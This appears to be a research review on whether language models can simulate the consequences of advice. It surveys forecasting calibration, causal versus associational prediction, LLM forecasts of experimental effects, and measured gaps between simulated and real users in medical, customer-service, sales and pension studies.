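Language models' probabilities are fairly well calibrated away from the extremes. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that Cassi does not correct its final probabilities, because current models are already broadly well calibrated. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, is a little less favourable. It reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of bots' forecasts from two earlier tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Platt scaling fits a curve to past results and uses it to make a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Murphy found no significant gain from a similar correction to his system, which averages five separate runs.

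When a correction does help, fitting it requires questions of the same kind whose outcomes are already known. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have thousands of these, but someone simulating the results of career advice may have very few. A correction fitted to questions about elections and share prices could be wrong for questions about resignations.

### From public events to private choices

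How well advice turns out depends partly on public conditions. For example, interest rates and the health of an industry affect a start-up's chances. The forecasting tournaments are good evidence that a model with search can forecast such conditions, but weaker evidence that it can forecast the factors that aren't public.

One reason is that many tournament questions are nearly settled. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. People rarely ask for advice on decisions that one-sided. Question writers also choose their wording carefully, yet Metaculus still had to annul 30 of its 327 spring questions. A question like "Will I be happier if I take this job?" has no agreed date or measure, so a simulator has to choose both before its prediction can be right or wrong.

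Habits that work in forecasting tournaments may also work poorly for judging the consequences of advice. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament did resolve "no". But someone who asks what will happen if they resign is asking about a situation in which the status quo has already changed.

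Predicting the consequences of advice is a conditional question, and forecasting tournaments have few of those. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes conditional questions as a promising extension because they matter for decisions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year before his November article and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. They also expected a new benchmark to provide better measurements within a few months.

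Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one version of events takes place. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. They then copied the saved game, made one change, and continued both versions. The change was either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.

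The game was difficult to forecast even without a change. Nine models from 2025 had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, when answering 50% every time would score 0.25. After being told about a change, all nine made forecasts that were, on average, closer to what happened in the altered game than their original forecasts were. But forecasts could still be far off. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 in the ordinary game, 0.165 when the prompt included an "if" that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. The model therefore had trouble with what the change would do rather than with the wording of a conditional question.

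Lee and colleagues describe these runs as demonstrations. The runs cover two interventions in a game with fixed rules, so they can't show how well today's models would predict the results of a career change. They do show that a model can score well at predicting what will happen without scoring well at predicting what would happen if someone acted.

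## Predicting the difference an action makes

Sorenson and colleagues' Danish data showed that comparing people who took an action with people who didn't can exaggerate the action's effect. The comparison can even get the direction of the effect wrong, despite complete and accurate records.

Suppose half of all legal cases are hard and half are easy, and people with hard cases are more likely to hire a lawyer:

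| Case | Hire a lawyer | Win with a lawyer | Win without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Easy | 20% | 90% | 80% |

A lawyer raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points in both kinds of case, from 30% to 40% in hard cases and from 80% to 90% in easy ones. But 80% of the people with lawyers have hard cases, so they win 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of the time overall. Only 20% of the people without lawyers have hard cases, so they win 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70% of the time. Anyone who saw only these two overall rates would think that having a lawyer lowers the chance of winning by 20 points.

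Let $X$ be hiring a lawyer, $Y$ winning, and $c$ the kind of case. The win rate among people who hired a lawyer is $P(Y\mid X)$. The win rate if everyone hired one is $P(Y\mid do(X))$, where $do(X)$ means that something outside the situation sets $X$, so people's own reasons for choosing it no longer matter. The two are

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_c P(c\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,c),\qquad P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(c)\,P(Y\mid X,c).$$

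They differ only in the mix of cases. The first uses the mix among people who hired lawyers, where 80% of cases are hard, and the second uses the mix among everyone, where 50% are hard. The second gives a win rate of 65% with a lawyer and 55% without, which recovers the 10-point benefit of having a lawyer. This works only because $c$ covers everything that affects both hiring and winning, which real data rarely guarantee.

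A consequence simulator needs to predict the second quantity. If it predicts the first, its predicted win rate is 15 points too low for hiring a lawyer and 15 points too high for going without, so it underestimates the benefit of hiring one by 30 points. A reward built on these predictions would train an assistant to talk people out of hiring lawyers.

### How the wrong comparison gets into a model

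Language models learn largely from accounts of what people did and how it turned out, many of which leave out why people made the choice. *Better Think Thrice (2026)* argues formally that models trained on outcomes that occurred learn to approximate only those outcomes, not what would have happened otherwise. That is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, since text also includes reports of randomised trials and plain explanations of why a choice and an outcome occur together, such as that people in serious trouble hire lawyers. A model could learn either what tends to follow a choice or what difference the choice makes, and its answer may depend on which one the prompt brings up.

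Running a simulated experiment doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, even when the same simulated person receives both treatments. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach asks technical questions about his training, and the other chats about exercise in general terms. To keep the first conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete, while in the second it plays someone less active. If the man in the second conversation reports being happier with his coach, the coach may be better, or the man may be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this user drift. As with the kind of case in the lawyer problem, the model fills in the man's unstated traits from $P(c\mid X)$ when it should use $P(c)$.

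Researchers looked for drift by asking simulated people about traits the treatment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. In one setting, an assistant discussed a book or film either favourably or unfavourably. In another, a leading statement came before a political survey question. In most models, answers about these traits differed between treatments, though the two smallest and oldest models showed little drift in the film conversations.

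Lin and colleagues' remedy is to ask the simulated people for more details, pick one set of answers at random from the two versions, and add it to the description that both versions start from. Standard details such as region, income and education sometimes made the drift worse. Questions about the particular treatment and outcome usually reduced it. In the lawyer example, telling both versions that the case is hard would restore the correct 10-point difference, but someone has to know to specify the difficulty. They also found that the estimated effects settled after several rounds of added detail, though not necessarily on the right value.

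### Realistic responses, inaccurate effects

Developers often check whether a simulator's simulated people respond like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulators that pass this check also predict effects well. They might not, because an error cancels out of the predicted effect only if it is the same with and without the action. A simulator that overestimates everyone's answer by 20 points, with or without a campaign message, gets the message's effect right. If a simulator is instead 5 points too high with the message and 5 too low without it, its errors on individual answers are a quarter the size, but it overestimates the effect by 10 points.

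Li and Ji used a randomised experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person received one of 11 interventions meant to influence their views on climate change, or none. The interventions included reading a statement of the scientific consensus and writing a letter from one's future self. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a work task that could get up to eight trees planted. They put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

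In the simulation, a language model received a real participant's profile, including age, country, education, possessions and political views, and the text of any intervention the participant had seen. It then predicted that person's responses. Li and Ji compared three models against two kinds of regression, ordinary least squares and LASSO (a version that drops weak predictors).

| Method | Average error for individuals | Average error in treatment effects |
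|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting individuals but only about half as good at predicting effects. However, the regressions had the advantage of data on how people responded to each intervention, because Li and Ji fitted them separately to each intervention group. They would be no use for an untried intervention, which is when a simulator would be most valuable. The comparison therefore supports the claim that realistic responses can hide large errors in effects more strongly than the claim that regression could replace a simulator.

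Choosing the most realistic prompt usually increased the error in predicted effects. Li and Ji compared prompts on 5,093 people who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental results would have to do. The most realistic prompt included the actual responses of six similar people. It lowered the individual error to between 22.8 and 25.0 points for all three models, but raised the error in effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude 3 Haiku's error in effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A second prompt asked the model to work out the person's environmental values and beliefs before predicting a response. It reduced the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but its realism was mixed, so a developer choosing by realism would not consistently select it.

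Realism was also a poor predictor of where a model's effect estimates would be reliable. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic responses and the ten with the most accurate effects. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments, one in 12 countries and one in 27.

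The largest errors concerned action. GPT-4o-mini's simulated people acted on their opinions far more than real people did. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with doing the tree-planting work. In the simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though the model had predicted the two outcomes separately. When Li and Ji rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern.

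This tight link can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that tied belief and action together most closely also gave the best overall estimates of effects. Telling the model to treat attitudes and behaviour as independent increased its error on action for all three interventions that Li and Ji tested. Telling it that behaviour changes less and more slowly than attitudes reduced the error for one intervention, made almost no difference for another, and increased the error by 8 points for the third. When judging advice, a simulator might take a person's enthusiasm about a plan as a sign that they will carry it out.

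The third model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All three were small or old by late 2026, and Li and Ji did no further training on them. Newer models might do much better, so the figures of 8.7 to 9.4 points aren't a good estimate of current accuracy. The reason for testing effects separately from responses is arithmetical, so it doesn't depend on the model.

### Getting the order right and the size wrong

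Other studies have found that language models predict the results of experiments surprisingly well. The best-known began as a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments (ones whose plans were recorded in advance) on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the participants' responses, and the differences between the simulated groups were its predicted effects. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90.

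The 2026 *Nature* version of Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. In a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, its correlations were lower than in the first set but comparable to those of pooled experts. Its predictions also systematically overestimated effect sizes. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the paper, estimates that they were about twice too large, and notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone.

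A model's predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still exaggerate them. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. The model gets the direction and ranking right but doubles every effect. The correlation can also be high when some signs are wrong. If the true effects are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and the model predicts 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the correlation is again 1, but anyone who used the first message because of its prediction would move opinion in the wrong direction.

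Agreement on whether an effect exists can also overstate a simulator's accuracy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large replication in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 psychology and management experiments. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. A simulator that finds an effect almost everywhere will find most of the real ones, but if used to judge advice, it would tend to predict that even recommendations that do nothing make a difference.

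*The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects in the same replication but only 47% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Personal advice can involve such interactions. Someone deciding whether to join a start-up, for example, is asking what joining would do for a person with their savings, family and skills.

Field experiments measure people's behaviour in ordinary settings, so they come closer to the consequences of advice than surveys do. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 such experiments, mostly from economics, with about 78% accuracy. That figure is the share of outcomes predicted correctly, so it is again little guide to how well the system predicts the size of effects.

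### Newer models and unpublished results

The strongest evidence on how well models predict the size of an effect comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. She gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked for the size of each effect. The models could not have seen the results, because they had no web access and she used only findings that first became public after a model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 forecasts from 21 papers released since May 2026.

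Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit that shows how large a change is compared with the ordinary spread between people. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. Many effects in economics are close to zero, so the error means more when set beside simple guesses:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | With sampling noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
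| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

The last column covers the 19 papers for which Vivalt could subtract the random error in the studies' own results. GPT-6 Astra's squared error on those papers was 62% lower than that of a forecaster who always predicted no effect. The other recent models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, came close to GPT-6 Astra, with unadjusted errors between 0.0226 and 0.0235.

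The exaggeration had also mostly disappeared. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10 SD, the real effect was higher by 0.086 SD on average, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were similar. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Better models may explain the improvement, but the method may also have contributed. Vivalt asked the models to predict the effect directly, whereas the GPT-4 studies simulated two groups of people and subtracted one average from the other. If the method explains much of the improvement, developers of consequence simulators might get more accurate predictions by asking directly what difference a piece of advice would make than by simulating two lives and comparing them.

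Vivalt's sample of 21 papers is small, and a few papers with large errors strongly influence her averages. Her models also had much more information than a typical request for advice provides. A registered plan describes the intervention, the participants, the outcome and the timing, and she found that longer plans went with more accurate forecasts. Researchers also usually register plans for interventions that they have some reason to think might work. Someone worried about a job offer writes a few lines, and may be considering an action that nobody has studied.

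Another test with recent material also suggests that models' knowledge is useful but imperfect. *EconCausal (2025)* gives models an economic finding from one setting and tests them on the effect in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.6% of the main set and on 82.2% of 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025. Memory of older papers may explain some of that drop, but the two sets also draw on different sources, so the size of any memory effect is unclear.

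### How much accuracy depends on the action

A simulator can predict effects fairly well without knowing which action it is judging. In medicine, for instance, the disease and the way a trial measures success already reveal a lot about how large a difference to expect. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured how much the treatment itself adds. He asked models to predict the difference in outcome between treated and comparison groups in clinical trials, first with the full description of the trial and then with everything that identified the treatment removed. His measure, interventional skill, is

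$$1-\frac{\text{mean squared error with the treatment shown}}{\text{mean squared error with it hidden}}.$$

The test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials with results posted since 2023. Compared with always guessing the average effect, Claude Sonnet 5 removed 57% of the squared error when it could see the treatment and 46% when it couldn't. Seeing the treatment therefore removed only a fifth of the error left when it was hidden, an interventional skill of 0.20. Two weaker language models scored 0.08, about the smallest value the test could detect. A conventional statistical model trained on the trial registry scored −0.12 because it removed 21% of the error when it could see the treatment and more when it couldn't.

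Claude Sonnet 5's predictions did depend on the treatment description. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups, the predicted difference changed sign in 86% of cases. The score of 0.20 may also understate the model's skill, because a language model could guess the class of the hidden drug from the rest of the description 45% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 5 may have seen some of the results in training. Koyun could rule this out only for one of the weaker models, Llama 3.1 70B, on 217 trial comparisons. Llama's interventional skill on those comparisons was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether having seen results in training helped it on the others.

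### Which predictions help with decisions

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests these skills separately, at three levels, in Freeciv, the strategy game that Lee and colleagues also used. At the first level, association forecasting, a model reads a game's history and predicts what will happen next, such as how rich each civilisation will be. At the second, it infers things that the reports don't state, such as how aggressive a civilisation is or how often disasters strike. At the third, it predicts the effect of a change to a saved game, as in Lee and colleagues' test. The changes in *CivWorldBench* are to such things as a treasury or one civilisation's attitude to another.

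Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of these changes better than chance, but they predicted the size badly. The score for size is

$$C=1-\frac{\sum|\hat d-d|}{\sum|d|},$$

where $d$ is the real effect and $\hat d$ the predicted one. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. A model that predicts a gain of 10 when the real gain is 4 scores −0.5, despite having the direction right. In the main setting all eleven models scored below zero, with Claude Opus 5 the best at −0.08. They overreacted: on the whole they changed their forecasts as much after a trivial edit as after a real one.

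Better knowledge of the game helped considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Random events in the game limit even a perfectly informed forecaster to about 0.39.

Li and colleagues then tested which of these skills is associated with useful advice. Four models each advised the same game-playing agent in 36 game worlds, and the researchers compared the agent's score with its score when it reviewed its own plan. The percentages below show how much of the gap between the baseline and the estimated ceiling each adviser closed on each skill.

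| Adviser | Association forecasting | Hidden traits and rules | Effects of changes, overall | Effects of changes, direction only | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | 30% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | 35% | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | 24% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | 25% | −0.66 |

Of the four advisers, Kimi K3 was the best at association forecasting and gave the least useful advice. Li and colleagues conclude that decision-making depends on abilities that ordinary forecasting tests don't measure. The advisers rank in the same order on usefulness as on hidden traits and rules, and the two most useful advisers were also the best at predicting the direction of a change. The overall score for predicting changes tracks usefulness less closely, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest but gave the most useful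 advice. With only four advisers and several skills to compare, one skill could easily match the usefulness ranking by chance.

Two examples from the paper make the link with hidden traits more plausible, because in both games the right advice depended on what a rival intended to do. In one, the agent had mistaken a conditional chance of losing a city for a certainty. Claude Opus 5 corrected this and told the agent to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol advised higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, so the agent lost research.

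## Simulating how people act on advice

In the *CivWorldBench* games, the advice went to another program. When advice goes to a person, it can have its intended effect only if the person discloses the relevant facts, understands the reply, decides to follow it, carries it out well, and persists. A user simulator's errors on these steps compound. If 80% of the people who reach each step complete it, $0.8^5$, or 33%, complete all five. A simulator that assumes 90% at each step predicts 59%, nearly twice as many.

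In the start-up example, errors like these exaggerated the gap between two replies or put them in the wrong order.

Researchers have compared simulated people with real ones on some of these parts much more than on others:

| Part | In the start-up example | What the comparisons measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mentioning that the firm has eight employees | What people reveal, and when, in customer-service conversations |
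| Understanding | Seeing that the advice to leave depends on having six months of savings | Final answers to medical scenarios, which also depend on trust |
| Following | Resigning | Mostly the next message in a conversation |
| Carrying out | Saving the money and negotiating the contract | Very little beyond short editing tasks |
| Persistence | Still working there a year later | Whether a customer stays interested during a conversation |

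### Where medical advice gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website.

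When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

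In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases. This suggests that, on average, about 26 percentage points of the information loss came before a model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 points came after.

Part of the earlier loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the first message gave only partial information, though seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. Even a small omission could change the advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

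The later loss is harder to attribute to one cause. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions on people's final lists, 39% were correct, so people picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance. Someone who left out a correct suggestion may have missed it, misunderstood it or not believed it, and the trial can't distinguish these. The participants were also acting out somebody else's symptoms and using assistants from 2024, so the percentages may differ for people who are actually ill and use newer assistants.

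### Patients who all do the same thing

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use everyday language and rely on the scenario and the assistant. It had ten conversations for each pairing of scenario and assistant, 300 in all.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
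| Chose the right action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients lost some of the information about conditions, though far less than real people did, and they lost none when choosing an action. They also behaved almost identically to each other. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. A developer couldn't use a simulator like this to learn that a reply would help about half of the people who read it.

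The simulated results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted lines predicting people's accuracy from that of the simulated patients. For choosing an action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three assistants. A slope of 0.33 means that people were about 33 points more accurate in scenarios where every simulated patient was right than in scenarios where every one was wrong. If the simulation were perfect, the difference would be 100 points. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, which is essentially no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per assistant.

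The simulator was one model from 2024 with a short prompt, and developers now take more care. *SIM-UT* (2026), for example, tested medical triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India on simulated users whose characters came from real conversations. It still warns that real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones, and that the chatbots need monitoring after release.

### Customers who make it easy

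Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a broader comparison in March 2026. They had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent. They summarised the resemblance in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\big).$$

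The first four terms compare behaviour. $D_1$ covers style, such as length and politeness. $D_2$ covers how much information customers give and how early, $D_3$ covers questions and expressions of uncertainty, and $D_4$ covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. Each is an average over several measurements. If a measurement is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, it scores

$$100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

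For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained polite phrases, against 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48.

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its rate with real ones. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaged the gaps across bands, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

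Zhou and colleagues found that the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The gap was widest in style, where DeepSeek scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

Because the index weights its six parts equally, a simulator with a low overall score can still do well on one part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but its calibration error of 0.081 was the lowest of all the simulators and equal to the figure for people. It may be a better choice than DeepSeek, whose error was 0.119, for a developer who wants to know whether customers get what they wanted.

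Most of the general-purpose simulators made tasks easier for the agent than people did. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer in the same task, answered in full, polite sentences and finished in three turns. After a mistake, simulated customers tended to change plans politely, whereas people were more likely to complain.

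Their ratings were too favourable as well. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 in detail and found that it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, but was slightly too strict about whether the agent had completed the task. Inflated ratings would matter most in designs like Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, where the simulated customer is also the evaluator.

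Simulated people can also react to a change in their situation in the opposite way to real people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes a test in which real users disclose more information when they have explicit control over it, but some simulated users disclosed less.

### Pushing back and walking away

Unlike a real person, a user simulator may understand the subject too well. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared real users' replies with simulated ones in conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. In each conversation, the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Users simulated by GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

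The simulated users responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a separate model judged incorrect, users simulated by GPT-6 Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user objected to it, even though it was supposed to be their own belief.

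If simulated people spot bad advice that real people would accept, a simulator will underestimate the harm that advice does. These percentages don't measure the size of that error, because someone can dispute a claim and still act on it. The error also varies between models. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 played the users, the difference between their responses to challenges and to endorsements was about as large as in real people, but they pushed back much more often overall. Huang used a language model to label the messages and had no human labels to check it against for this definition of pushback.

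Real people can also lose interest, but Zhou and colleagues gave their participants a goal to pursue, so none of them could decide they no longer wanted the flight. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for partners for their adult children. 793 of the parents later paid. At several points in a conversation, a simulator wrote the parent's next message, and another model classified the simulated and real messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

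Simulated customers were too keen by an average of 0.09 steps when the real customer eventually paid, and by 0.40 steps when they didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked the price. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones, so an agent trained on the simulator would learn to pitch too much.

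Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error shrank from 0.24 steps too keen to 0.04 steps too reluctant. But the difference between the errors for non-buyers and buyers only fell from 0.30 to 0.29, because the simulator was now too reluctant when playing buyers. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem.

That conclusion may be too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far, but one will next write "Busy" and never pay, while the other will ask the price and then pay. A simulator that produces each message half the time has the probabilities right, but it will seem too willing to buy compared with the first customer and too reluctant compared with the second. A training reward averages over everyone who might be in a given situation, so the simulator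 has to get those probabilities right but doesn't have to predict which customer will do what. The exaggerated response to sales pitches is stronger evidence of a fault, because it was measured by comparing averages over buyers and non-buyers together.

### Following part of the advice

People often follow advice partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choices.

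To measure compliance, Choi and colleagues placed each portfolio on a scale with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. If everyone had followed the advice exactly, the two groups' final averages would have differed by 1, but they differed by about 0.37. Most people (81%) revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but they made only about half of the suggested change. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

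A simulator that lets people only accept or reject advice would miss cases where they follow part of it. Partial compliance can leave someone worse off than following all of the advice or none of it. For example, someone told to take a start-up's offer but keep six months of savings might resign with only two months of savings.

People can also like advice without changing what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Before their final decision, they chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice.

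People rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A simulator that predicts compliance from how convincing a reply seems would have predicted a larger effect from AI advice than from human advice. The actions of Li and Ji's simulated people similarly followed their opinions too closely.

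The result doesn't show that people ignored their advisers. Maier and colleagues found that 87% of the AI advisers and 47% of the human ones affirmed what the person was doing, so many people received little advice to change anything. When advisers did suggest an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans, so donations might have matched even if people had followed the suggestions closely.

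People probably didn't follow the AI's suggestions exactly, though. The AI suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations. If everyone in those conversations had donated the suggested amount, the other 36% would have had to donate only about £6.50 on average to bring the group's average down to £25.80. So a simulator that assumes full compliance would probably have overestimated donations.

These two experiments don't give a general compliance rate. In a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed personal advice from an AI. A simulator needs a separate estimate for each kind of decision, and probably for each kind of person, because someone who follows advice to resign has much more to lose than someone who moves an imaginary pension.

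### Carrying it out

Simulated people may also put in more effort than real ones. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had 30 people and GPT-4o edit summaries to suit particular readers. GPT-4o's versions for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's versions. Some people showed signs of fatigue and simply cut sentences. The study excluded 16 participants who made no changes to the first summary, so the gap in effort was probably larger among everyone recruited.

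How people use an assistant may also affect how well they later perform without it. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied people solving Connect Four and Othello puzzles, first with an assistant and then alone. The assistant always had the best next move, so everyone had access to equally good advice. People who explained their thinking to it tended to do better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). More capable players may talk to an assistant differently, so the conversations may not have caused the difference in performance. Even so, a simulator that tracks only whether someone received and accepted good advice would not capture this difference.

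None of these comparisons tracks simulated and real people after a task ends, so they don't test whether a simulator can predict who will still be following the advice months later, which matters for decisions like leaving a job.

### The range of real behaviour

A simulator can be right about the average person and still leave out most kinds of people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues tested 24 simulators for this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (May 2026). They had each simulator pursue the users' goals from 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and supplied background. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

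The main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical. Between two groups of real users, it was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The best for writing was UserLM-8b, at 0.411, but its WildChat training data may have included some of the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next, at 0.466.

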